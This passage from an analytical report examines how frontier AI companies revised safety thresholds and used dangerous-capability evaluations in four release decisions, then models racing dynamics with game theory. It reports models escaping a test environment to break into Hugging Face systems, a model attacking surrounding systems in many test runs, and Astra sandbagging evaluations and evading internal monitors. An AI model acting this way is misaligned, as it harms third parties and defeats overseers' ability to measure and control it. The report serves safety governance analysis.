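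| April 2026, Google DeepMind | Critical levels only | Earlier tracked levels and higher security | Address significant risks before they become critical | None named | Stricter |
| July 2026, Anthropic | Unclear whether AI's contribution counts when overall progress is steady | It does not count | Steady progress may simply continue | Models of July 15 | Looser |

Six of the eleven changes loosened the rules, two tightened them, and three were mixed or unclear. If each of the eight clear changes had been equally likely to go either way, at least six would have loosened the rules about 14% of the time, so chance could explain the imbalance. A cautious company might also set its first thresholds low on purpose, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen them. The tally is rough. It counts a minor scheduling rule the same as a rewrite of the whole policy, and six of its rows are Anthropic's,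 partly because Anthropic publishes a detailed changelog.

The timing fits the defence better in some cases than in others. Anthropic relaxed its autonomy threshold before any model was known to have reached it, as a company correcting a bad guess should. But it narrowed the insider rule in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. It made its 2026 revisions to the AI research threshold as it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached that threshold.

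Some revisions would fall near releases by chance. If a company releases a major model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has a 47% chance of falling within two weeks of a release. People also tend to notice flaws in a rule when they are about to apply it. A revision made while a model is approaching the threshold being revised is stronger evidence of a connection than one made near a release, but the model could still have prompted an honest correction.

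According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the revised AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company that only wanted to avoid that finding could have revised the wording again.

Publication dates show when a rule changed, but not why. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without clear justification, and argue that outsiders need changelogs that give reasons to distinguish legitimate adaptation from backsliding. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reasons, but outsiders cannot tell whether a plausible reason was the actual one. Internal drafts would be better evidence. For example, a draft of the July revision written before Anthropic's staff had any results from the models METR examined would show that those results did not prompt the revision.

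## Four release decisions in detail

Individual release decisions are better evidence of a company's reasons than the dates of its revisions, because companies usually explain what their testers found and what they did next. This section covers four decisions, two by Anthropic and two by OpenAI, made between May 2025 and November 2026. In three of them, the company had to act while it was unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold.

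### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, without knowing whether the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

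Anthropic called the protections precautionary and noted that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But the clause about undetermined models seems to have required ASL-3. If Anthropic could not rule out the need for the protections, it had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold.

That clause would have required Anthropic to protect Opus 4 even if it had run no tests. A test could only exempt a model from the protections, as happened with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, launched the same day. Such a rule deliberately makes tests a form of clearance, but a company gains nothing from an inconclusive test.

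Anthropic designed the new protections to stop people from getting help with a whole weapons project, and did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. Programs called classifiers checked requests and answers in real time and blocked the dangerous ones. Anthropic paid outsiders to report ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's files. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the very large files, and staff would have a chance to notice. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that this security standard had to stop.

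Anthropic had started preparing ASL-3 protections before it tested Opus 4. It had found that Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but warned that its next models might. The "below threshold" result therefore led to more safety work, because Anthropic also used it to forecast what the next model could do. The early start makes it harder to isolate the effect of the Opus 4 tests. Because the work was already under way, an inconclusive result required little extra time, and there is no public sign that it delayed the launch.

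Later evidence hasn't settled whether Opus 4 needed the protections. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices, but was too small to exclude a large one. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its protective classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A model can therefore be rated correctly and still lack some of the protection its rating calls for.

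### gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. They are open-weight models, so anyone can download and retrain them. For such releases, OpenAI says in its framework that testers should further train the model themselves to approximate what an attacker could get from it.

OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared them with other models, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The retrained versions scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance them.

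OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High, even after OpenAI trained it with some of the best methods in the field.

OpenAI therefore had two arguments for release. The comparison with o3 suggested that gpt-oss was below the threshold, and the comparison with other open models suggested that the marginal risk was low.

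The first argument depends on o3's own rating, which Stein-Perlman had already challenged. If o3 belonged above the threshold, a model that scored somewhat lower might belong there too. A mistake about o3 would also have been easier to fix, because o3 ran on OpenAI's own servers.

The second argument doesn't depend on o3's rating. Its weakness is that "at or near" allows small increases, which can add up over a series of releases.

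A third difficulty is that a developer's testers can't outdo everyone who will ever work on an open-weight model. If there were a 5% chance each year that somebody would find a way to bring OpenAI's model over the threshold, the chance over five years would be 23%, and OpenAI could not then withdraw the model.

Later research on other models gives mixed evidence about how much OpenAI could have underestimated gpt-oss's hacking ability. A small token budget is unlikely to explain the low scores, because AISI found that extra tokens rarely helped models of that period. A weak harness might, since XBOW's harness got unexpectedly good hacking performance out of GPT-5, released the same month.

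A result of "below" probably did more to permit release in this decision than in the other three. A model rated High would have needed robust safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI could hardly have provided them for files that users can retrain. OpenAI would have had to hold the model back, make it less capable or find an exception to the rule. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release. But without the test and the rule, OpenAI might well have published the model on the same day or earlier, since comparable open models were already available.

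### Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra is harder to interpret because it followed a security incident that did not involve Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and broken into systems at Hugging Face.

Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Although this was an informal underestimate rather than a test result below a threshold, it is the clearest example in the four cases of a low estimate of ability leading to weaker protection and then to harm.

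The chronology below comes from OpenAI's announcements, except for the conference remarks, which Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or concluded |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work case by case |
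| After the incident, for two weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra |
| Week of August 3 | Staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
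| August 18 | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that many Astra and cyber workloads were still paused |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted |

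The evaluation cannot have caused the whole slowdown. OpenAI later tied the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, and its staff were talking about slower research the same week the company reached its conclusion about Astra. But the evaluation did lead OpenAI to pause Astra work that fell short of the new controls, and to extend monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools.

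Some training stopped for two weeks, and some experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced the Critical rating. OpenAI released Astra to the public 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot work out how long the delay was.

OpenAI continued some work on Astra, including training and tests that met the new controls. This can be reconciled in two ways with the halt that the framework requires for Critical models. First, the halt applies to a model that reaches the Critical level, and in August OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out. Second, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which need not take long. For a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development,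 and OpenAI did add some.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Outsiders therefore had no earlier standard to check those safeguards against, and OpenAI was working out what a Critical model required while preparing one for release.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens, and found and used two undisclosed flaws. Working with experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working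 attacks.

After that, OpenAI could not argue that Astra was too weak to be dangerous. Its case for release depended on the safeguards, so it relied on a different set of tests. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyber misuse, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was very hard. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra did not try in any.

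These tests can miss a danger just as ability tests can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

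OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Other users could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws but could not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

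OpenAI would probably still have paused some training because of the incident, even without the evaluation. Concern about losing staff may also have played a part. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The restrictions on Astra's cyber functions are easier to credit to the evaluation, because they target the specific ability it found.

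By November 17, OpenAI had launched two more models rated Critical for cybersecurity. That rating had interrupted development in August, but by November a model with it could have a regular launch if OpenAI considered the safeguards good enough.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

On August 14, 2026, four days before OpenAI described its pauses, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report. According to Axios, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report.

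One section dealt with the danger that AI might speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. Anthropic's threshold for this is met if, for example, the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's production systems. Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It kept its risk rating at "low", though its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models and no longer supported that rating well.

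According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the confidential version of the report. Its central estimate of how much research had accelerated was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

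The difference matters because the threshold is two. To show that a pace of 1.97 was below the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a measurement accurate to about 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic's best guess may have been below two, but the company had not ruled out a doubling.

METR had disagreed with Anthropic about the subject before. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

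METR then studied the acceleration directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The table gives the pace since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier pace.

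| Method | Estimated pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

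There are good reasons to be cautious about these figures. The lower estimate of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work might be slower. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

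Readers drew different conclusions about the danger. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation, AI would fully drive its own improvement in less than a year. In its separate review of the Risk Report, METR questioned whether the July models were below the threshold but agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of "low".

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, so it did not concede that it had been wrong about existing ones. A forecast can trigger precautions before a dangerous model exists, but the company has a lot of freedom over when to make one, because no particular score forces the decision.

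METR's findings may have prompted the statement, but the five-day gap is weak evidence of that. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so it must have known the conclusions before the public did.

The August result gave Anthropic an argument against a pause at a time when its main rival was pausing some work. The result could not have cleared the models for their first use inside the company, because employees were already using them widely. Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to slow down, because its policy promises a delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors.

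### Whether the results changed the pace

| Decision | The company's conclusion | What it did | Probable course without the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the threshold | Added protections, with no known delay | The same protections, if the policy still applied |
| gpt-oss | Below High | Published the files | Publication at about the same time, if no rule required the test |
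| Astra | Could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it | Paused some work, added monitoring and restricted cyber functions | A narrower slowdown because of the Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic's automated research | Below the threshold, then met it by forecast | Reported the change, with no automatic obligation to delay | Continued use of the models in research |

None of the four cases provides good evidence that a "below" result brought a release date forward. For gpt-oss, the result removed an obstacle that the company's own framework had created. For Anthropic's research, it supported a decision to continue. Both cases are consistent with the result serving as clearance, but if the company would have gone ahead anyway, the result didn't speed up its decision.

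The evidence that an "above" result slows companies down is somewhat better, though it comes almost entirely from Astra. The evaluation added to a slowdown that had already begun, and the release followed within a month. With Opus 4, the result mainly affected protections. A company that prepares safeguards early can respond to a worrying result without losing much time, so a short delay doesn't show that it ignored the test.

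The companies also treated uncertainty differently. In May 2025, Anthropic protected Opus 4 as if the model had reached the threshold, because it could not rule that out. In August 2026, it thought a doubling of research speed was plausible but still told the public that the speedup was below a factor of two. OpenAI took a middle course with Astra that month, restricting work on the model without halting it. Whether an unclear result leads to restrictions or clears the model therefore depends largely on which conclusion the company adopts by default.

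### Why four cases cannot give a rate

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were released with different protections, which shows that tests sometimes affect a company's choices. Estimating how often they do would require a representative sample of decisions, including uneventful ones.

Publicised cases are a biased sample. When a company pauses work for safety, it has good reason to announce the pause and journalists have good reason to report it. But if a manager reads a reassuring result and brings a launch forward by two weeks, probably nobody outside the company will find out.

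In an invented example, developers make 200 release decisions. Worrying test results slow down 10 of them, and reassuring results speed up 30. The companies publicise eight of the slowdowns and one of the accelerations. Anyone who counted only the public cases would find eight times as many slowdowns as accelerations, when there were really three times as many accelerations as slowdowns. The real proportions could equally be the other way round, and no one could tell from the public cases alone.

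These four decisions also come from only two companies, and they are not independent. OpenAI rated gpt-oss partly by comparing it with a model it had rated earlier. Anthropic's Risk Report and OpenAI's announcement about Astra appeared a week apart, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and facing questions about models that had broken into outside systems.

Even four independent decisions picked at random would be far too few to estimate how often test results change what the company does. If the results had changed what it did in three of the four, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%.

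## Formal models of reassurance in a race

Researchers can supplement the few public cases by using game theory to work out what rational rivals would do if they learned that a technology was less dangerous than they had feared. A model specifies the players, their options and each player's payoff from every outcome. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

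Formal models of a race can show whether, and under what conditions, reassurance could add to the danger even if every player acts rationally, but they can't measure how companies behave.

### When rivals use a safety gain to be bolder

People sometimes take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. The blog post *Notes on risk compensation* gives the classic example, a 1975 study by Peltzman that found drivers largely cancelled out car safety improvements by driving more dangerously.

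Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply the idea to rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper. Two states compete to deploy a powerful new technology, such as a military use of AI. Each can deploy early or wait until it knows how to reduce the risks, and each can choose a more powerful version or a safer one. A state does best if it wins, worse if its rival wins, and worst if either causes a disaster, which harms both. If the states have been avoiding the riskiest versions, making those versions safer will do less good than expected and may do harm, because it gives both states a reason to start using them.

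An invented example with two companies shows how this can happen. Each company chooses between a cautious and a bold version of its next AI model. If both choose the same version, each has a 50% chance of winning the market. If only one chooses the bold version, it has a 60% chance. Only the winner's model goes into wide use, so only that model can cause a disaster. Winning is worth 100 to a company, losing is worth 50, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The cautious version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The table gives a company's average payoff at three levels of risk for the bold version.

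| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Bold version 20% risky | Bold version 8% risky | Bold version 1% risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Cautious | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Bold | Cautious | 67.6 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Cautious | Bold | 63.2 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Bold | Bold | 60.0 | 69.0 | 74.3 |

When the bold version carries a 20% risk of disaster, each company does better with the cautious version whatever its rival does, so both choose it and the chance of disaster is 2%. A safety advance then cuts the bold version's risk to 8%, which makes it the better choice for each company whatever its rival does. Both switch, and the chance of disaster rises to 8%. Each company's payoff falls from 73.5 to 69, so both would have been better off without the advance. They would gain by agreeing to stay cautious, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

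If the advance had cut the bold version's risk to 1%, both companies would still have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen from 2% to 1%. In this example, an advance makes the race more dangerous if it leaves the bold version's risk between 2% and about 10%.

The example may exaggerate the problem, because companies choose between only two versions, so a small change in payoffs can cause a large jump in risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and colleagues, in which companies choose from a range of safety and performance levels. Competition can also cancel a safety gain in that model, but a net rise in risk requires assumptions that Modeling Cooperation calls quite restrictive and highly unlikely to apply in practice. If companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can,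 safety gains always reduce risk in the model, because companies cannot push performance further in response.

### Changing the danger and changing beliefs about it

A safety advance makes a model less dangerous, while a dangerous-capability test changes only what people believe about it. The companies in the two-company example act on what they believe the risk to be, so they respond in the same way to either kind of news, even though the chance of disaster depends on the true risk.

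| Event | Bold version's risk, as believed afterwards | Bold version's true risk | Version both companies use | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 20% | Cautious | 2% |
| Safety advance | 8% | 8% | Bold | 8% |
| False negative | 8% | 20% | Bold | 20% |
| Accurate negative, modest risk | 8% | 8% | Bold | 8% |
| Accurate negative, very low risk | 1% | 1% | Bold | 1% |

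The false negative makes a disaster ten times as likely. Both companies take the same extra risk as they did after the safety advance, but this time the bold version is no safer than before. Each expects an average payoff of 69, but the actual average is 60.

An accurate negative can also raise the chance of disaster. If the bold version's risk was only 8%, the companies had stayed with the cautious version because they overestimated the danger. A correct test removes that fear, so they switch to the bold version and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 8%. Better testing would prevent the false negative but not this increase, which comes from the race. If the test correctly finds a risk of 1%, the same switch lowers the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%.

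The example counts only the companies' payoffs and the chance of disaster. If the bold version also did a lot of good, for instance in medicine, the public might reasonably accept some extra risk.

Reassurance can have this effect even without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single laboratory that chooses how capable to make its AI, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The laboratory's payoff is C + k if it avoids catastrophe and zero otherwise, where k is the value of life without the AI. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative.

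Suppose k is 1. If S is 2, the laboratory chooses C = 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If safety work doubles to 4, the laboratory triples C to 3, and the chance falls to 47%. But if the laboratory only believes that safety work has doubled, it still chooses C = 3, and the true chance falls from 61% to 22%, a much larger drop than the real improvement causes.

These results assume that the laboratory can always gain by making its AI more capable. If raising C above 3 brings no further gain, more safety work eventually raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which reaches 90% at S = 30. Risk compensation is strongest when a developer, because of safety concerns, is keeping capability far below the level it would otherwise choose.

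One commenter on the post doubted that AI developers were showing much restraint of this kind. The post's author largely agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more powerful. OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra in August 2026 suggests that fear of danger now restrains at least one developer at times. A reassuring result at such a moment could matter more than it would have when companies released everything they could build.

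### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In practice, developers can choose among many levels of restriction, and nobody knows how loose the restrictions can be before disaster follows. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which two or more players each decide how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and give its owner a better chance of winning, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe for everybody. The shared risk depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

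A player with tighter restrictions than a rival's gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose they are.

In Polborn's numerical example, each step of loosening adds the same amount of risk. In the least dangerous equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

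where N is the number of players, π is the value of winning to the keenest player, measured against a catastrophe that costs 1, and α is how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology. With two players, π = 0.1 and α = 3, the chance is 6.7%. If α is 30, so that a small advantage nearly always wins, it rises to 42%, although a catastrophe is still ten times as bad as winning is good.

The formula doesn't include the risk that each step adds. If a safety advance makes every step half as dangerous, the players take twice as many steps and the chance of catastrophe stays at 6.7%, unless they reach a limit on how loose they can be.

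Polborn's players know how much risk each step adds, but the same reasoning applies when they are mistaken about it. If a false negative persuades them that each step is half as dangerous as it is, they take twice as many steps, and the true chance of catastrophe doubles from 6.7% to 13.3%. If they instead think each step is twice as dangerous as it is, the true chance is 3.3%, and an accurate test would raise it to 6.7%.

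Because one player sets the level for everyone, a single company with an unusually low estimate of the danger could matter more than the average estimate. Polborn's players differ in how much they want to win, but an optimist would plausibly have the same effect. The commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* made a related argument for evaluations: they can bring developers' estimates of the risk closer together, making it less likely that an outlier presses ahead. A test that corrects the most optimistic company could therefore slow the whole race, even if it reassures some of the others.

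Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study how far two firms advance their technology before they stop. The firms develop at the same fixed speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Pushing the frontier can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but existing technology carries no further risk once both have stopped.

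When the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the extra profit no longer outweighs the danger. If they find out too slowly, there are also equilibria in which they never stop and disaster is certain.

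Firms develop for longer before stopping when the risk is lower. Suppose that at time t, further development raises a firm's profit at a proportional rate of 1/(1 + t), and that disaster arrives at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The firms stop at time 9, when the two rates are equal, and the chance of disaster by then is 59%. If the true rate of disaster is 0.05 and the firms know it, they continue to time 19 and the chance is 61%, so halving the rate slightly raises the total risk. If they believe the rate is 0.05 when it is really 0.1, they also continue to time 19, but the chance of disaster is 85%.

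The number of rivals also matters, but its effect differs between models. In Polborn's example, going from two players to five lowers the chance of catastrophe from 6.7% to 4.5%, because a slightly bolder player is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the industry among more firms makes the race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which helps them build artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows them down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good.

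This model does not include reassuring news, but it suggests what a company might do with the savings from a clean test result. A company that no longer has to pay for a safeguard has more resources to spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when each firm has more resources, the technology is always expected to arrive sooner. Whether this makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

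### What a result reveals about the rival

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can mean that the technology is less dangerous than people feared, or that the model's developer is behind. Rivals may respond differently to each possibility.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine what happens when rivals learn how capable they each are. In their model, two states with different research abilities compete to build a powerful technology. Each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. Better performance raises a state's chance of winning. The winner then deploys the technology and causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures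 the enmity between them.

Revealing states' abilities leads them to compete less if one is far ahead, because the laggard has little chance of catching up and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If their abilities are close, it leads them to cut safety to gain an advantage.

The effect is clearest when the slightest lead in performance decides the race. The leader's safety level then equals the gap in ability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the race completely safe, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90% chance.

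Before the states learn the gap between their abilities, they don't know which of these races they are in. On average, the race is safer when both states' abilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless even a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. The race is at least as safe when neither state knows even its own ability as when both abilities are public, because neither can tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win.

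Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The US responded by rapidly building up its own arsenal. By 1961, when the US learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An accurate count might have slowed the American programme, but that historical judgement cannot be tested with the model.

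Reliable test results could calm an AI race in the same way if they showed that a feared rival was far behind. Results showing two companies almost level could have the opposite effect. In this model, states always know how much risk a given level of safety carries, so the model covers news about a rival's strength but not news that the technology itself is less dangerous.

### When fear of disaster holds rivals back

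Fear of a shared disaster can also keep both rivals at a safe pace, and reassurance can remove that restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. While the more advanced firm's technology is above this threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate of α as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate of β as its rival's technology advances.

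The firms may either race at full speed or pace themselves, which means keeping level with the safety threshold and taking no risk. Suppose they start level with each other and with the threshold, and disaster arrives at a constant rate while either firm is above the threshold. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the outcome depends on that rate as follows.

| Rate of disaster above the safety threshold | General condition | Outcome |
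| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at full speed throughout is not. |

Within the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

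In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the rate of disaster from the start. Suppose instead that both firms believed the rate was 1.2, and a test result then led them to believe it was 0.45. They would go from taking no risk to racing at full speed. Over one unit of time, the chance of disaster would be 36% if the test was right and 70% if the rate was actually 1.2.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, while a lower estimate of the danger makes it harder. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a rate of 0.45, the firms could now sustain pacing, and racing at full speed would no longer be an equilibrium. When the safe pace is faster, firms give up less profit by keeping to it. If a developer responds to a clean test by cutting its safety research, restraint could therefore weaken in two ways, because the test lowers the estimate of danger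 and the cut slows the growth of what firms can safely build.

Tests of internal models could also help sustain pacing if rivals learned early from the results that a firm had started racing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which a rival can't see it. For some intermediate levels of risk, pacing works only if the delay is short enough, because a long one lets a firm build a big lead before its rival can respond. At lower levels of risk, the firms would race even with full transparency.

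### Adding a pass-or-fail test

The models make different predictions partly because they treat different events as good news.

| Model | Good news | Predicted response | Effect on total risk | Important assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | The riskiest versions become safer | Bolder deployment, if rivals had been holding back | A smaller fall than expected, or a rise | Rivals can wait to learn how to reduce the risks |
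| Polborn | Each step becomes less dangerous | Looser restrictions | None in the numerical example | The loosest player sets the risk for everyone |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Development becomes less dangerous | Firms go further before stopping | Up or down | Stopping is permanent |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | The rate of disaster is low | Racing | Up, if firms had been pacing | Disaster ends both firms' profits |
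| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The rival is far behind | More safety | Down | Safety costs performance |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | None, but firms may gain resources | Faster development | Up or down | Resources for speed and safety are scarce |

None of these models contains a pass-or-fail test of a dangerous ability. Other models include testing, but use it differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety testing as part of a burden that slows developers down. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game with no rival developers, only an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned.

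Adding a test to the two-company example gives a rough idea of what such a model might predict. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the bold version has a dangerous ability. If it does, it has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it is harmless. The bold version's overall risk is 15%, which is high enough for both companies to choose the cautious version, which has a 2% risk.

Suppose both companies see and trust the test from the earlier 1,000-model example, which misses 40% of dangerous models. As before, 75% of models pass, and 16% of those are dangerous. The bold version's risk of disaster after a pass is therefore 8%, and both companies switch to it. After a fail, they stay cautious. The overall chance of disaster is 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 2%, or 6.5%, compared with 2% if nobody had run the test.

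The same test lowers the risk of disaster in a fiercer race. If losing is worth 10 to each company instead of 50, both use the bold version even without a test, and the chance of disaster is 15%. With the test, they still use the bold version after a pass but become cautious after a fail, which cuts the chance of disaster to 6.5%. The effect of a test therefore depends on what the companies would have done without it.

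| Testing | Chance of disaster if losing is worth 50 | Chance of disaster if losing is worth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 2% | 15% |
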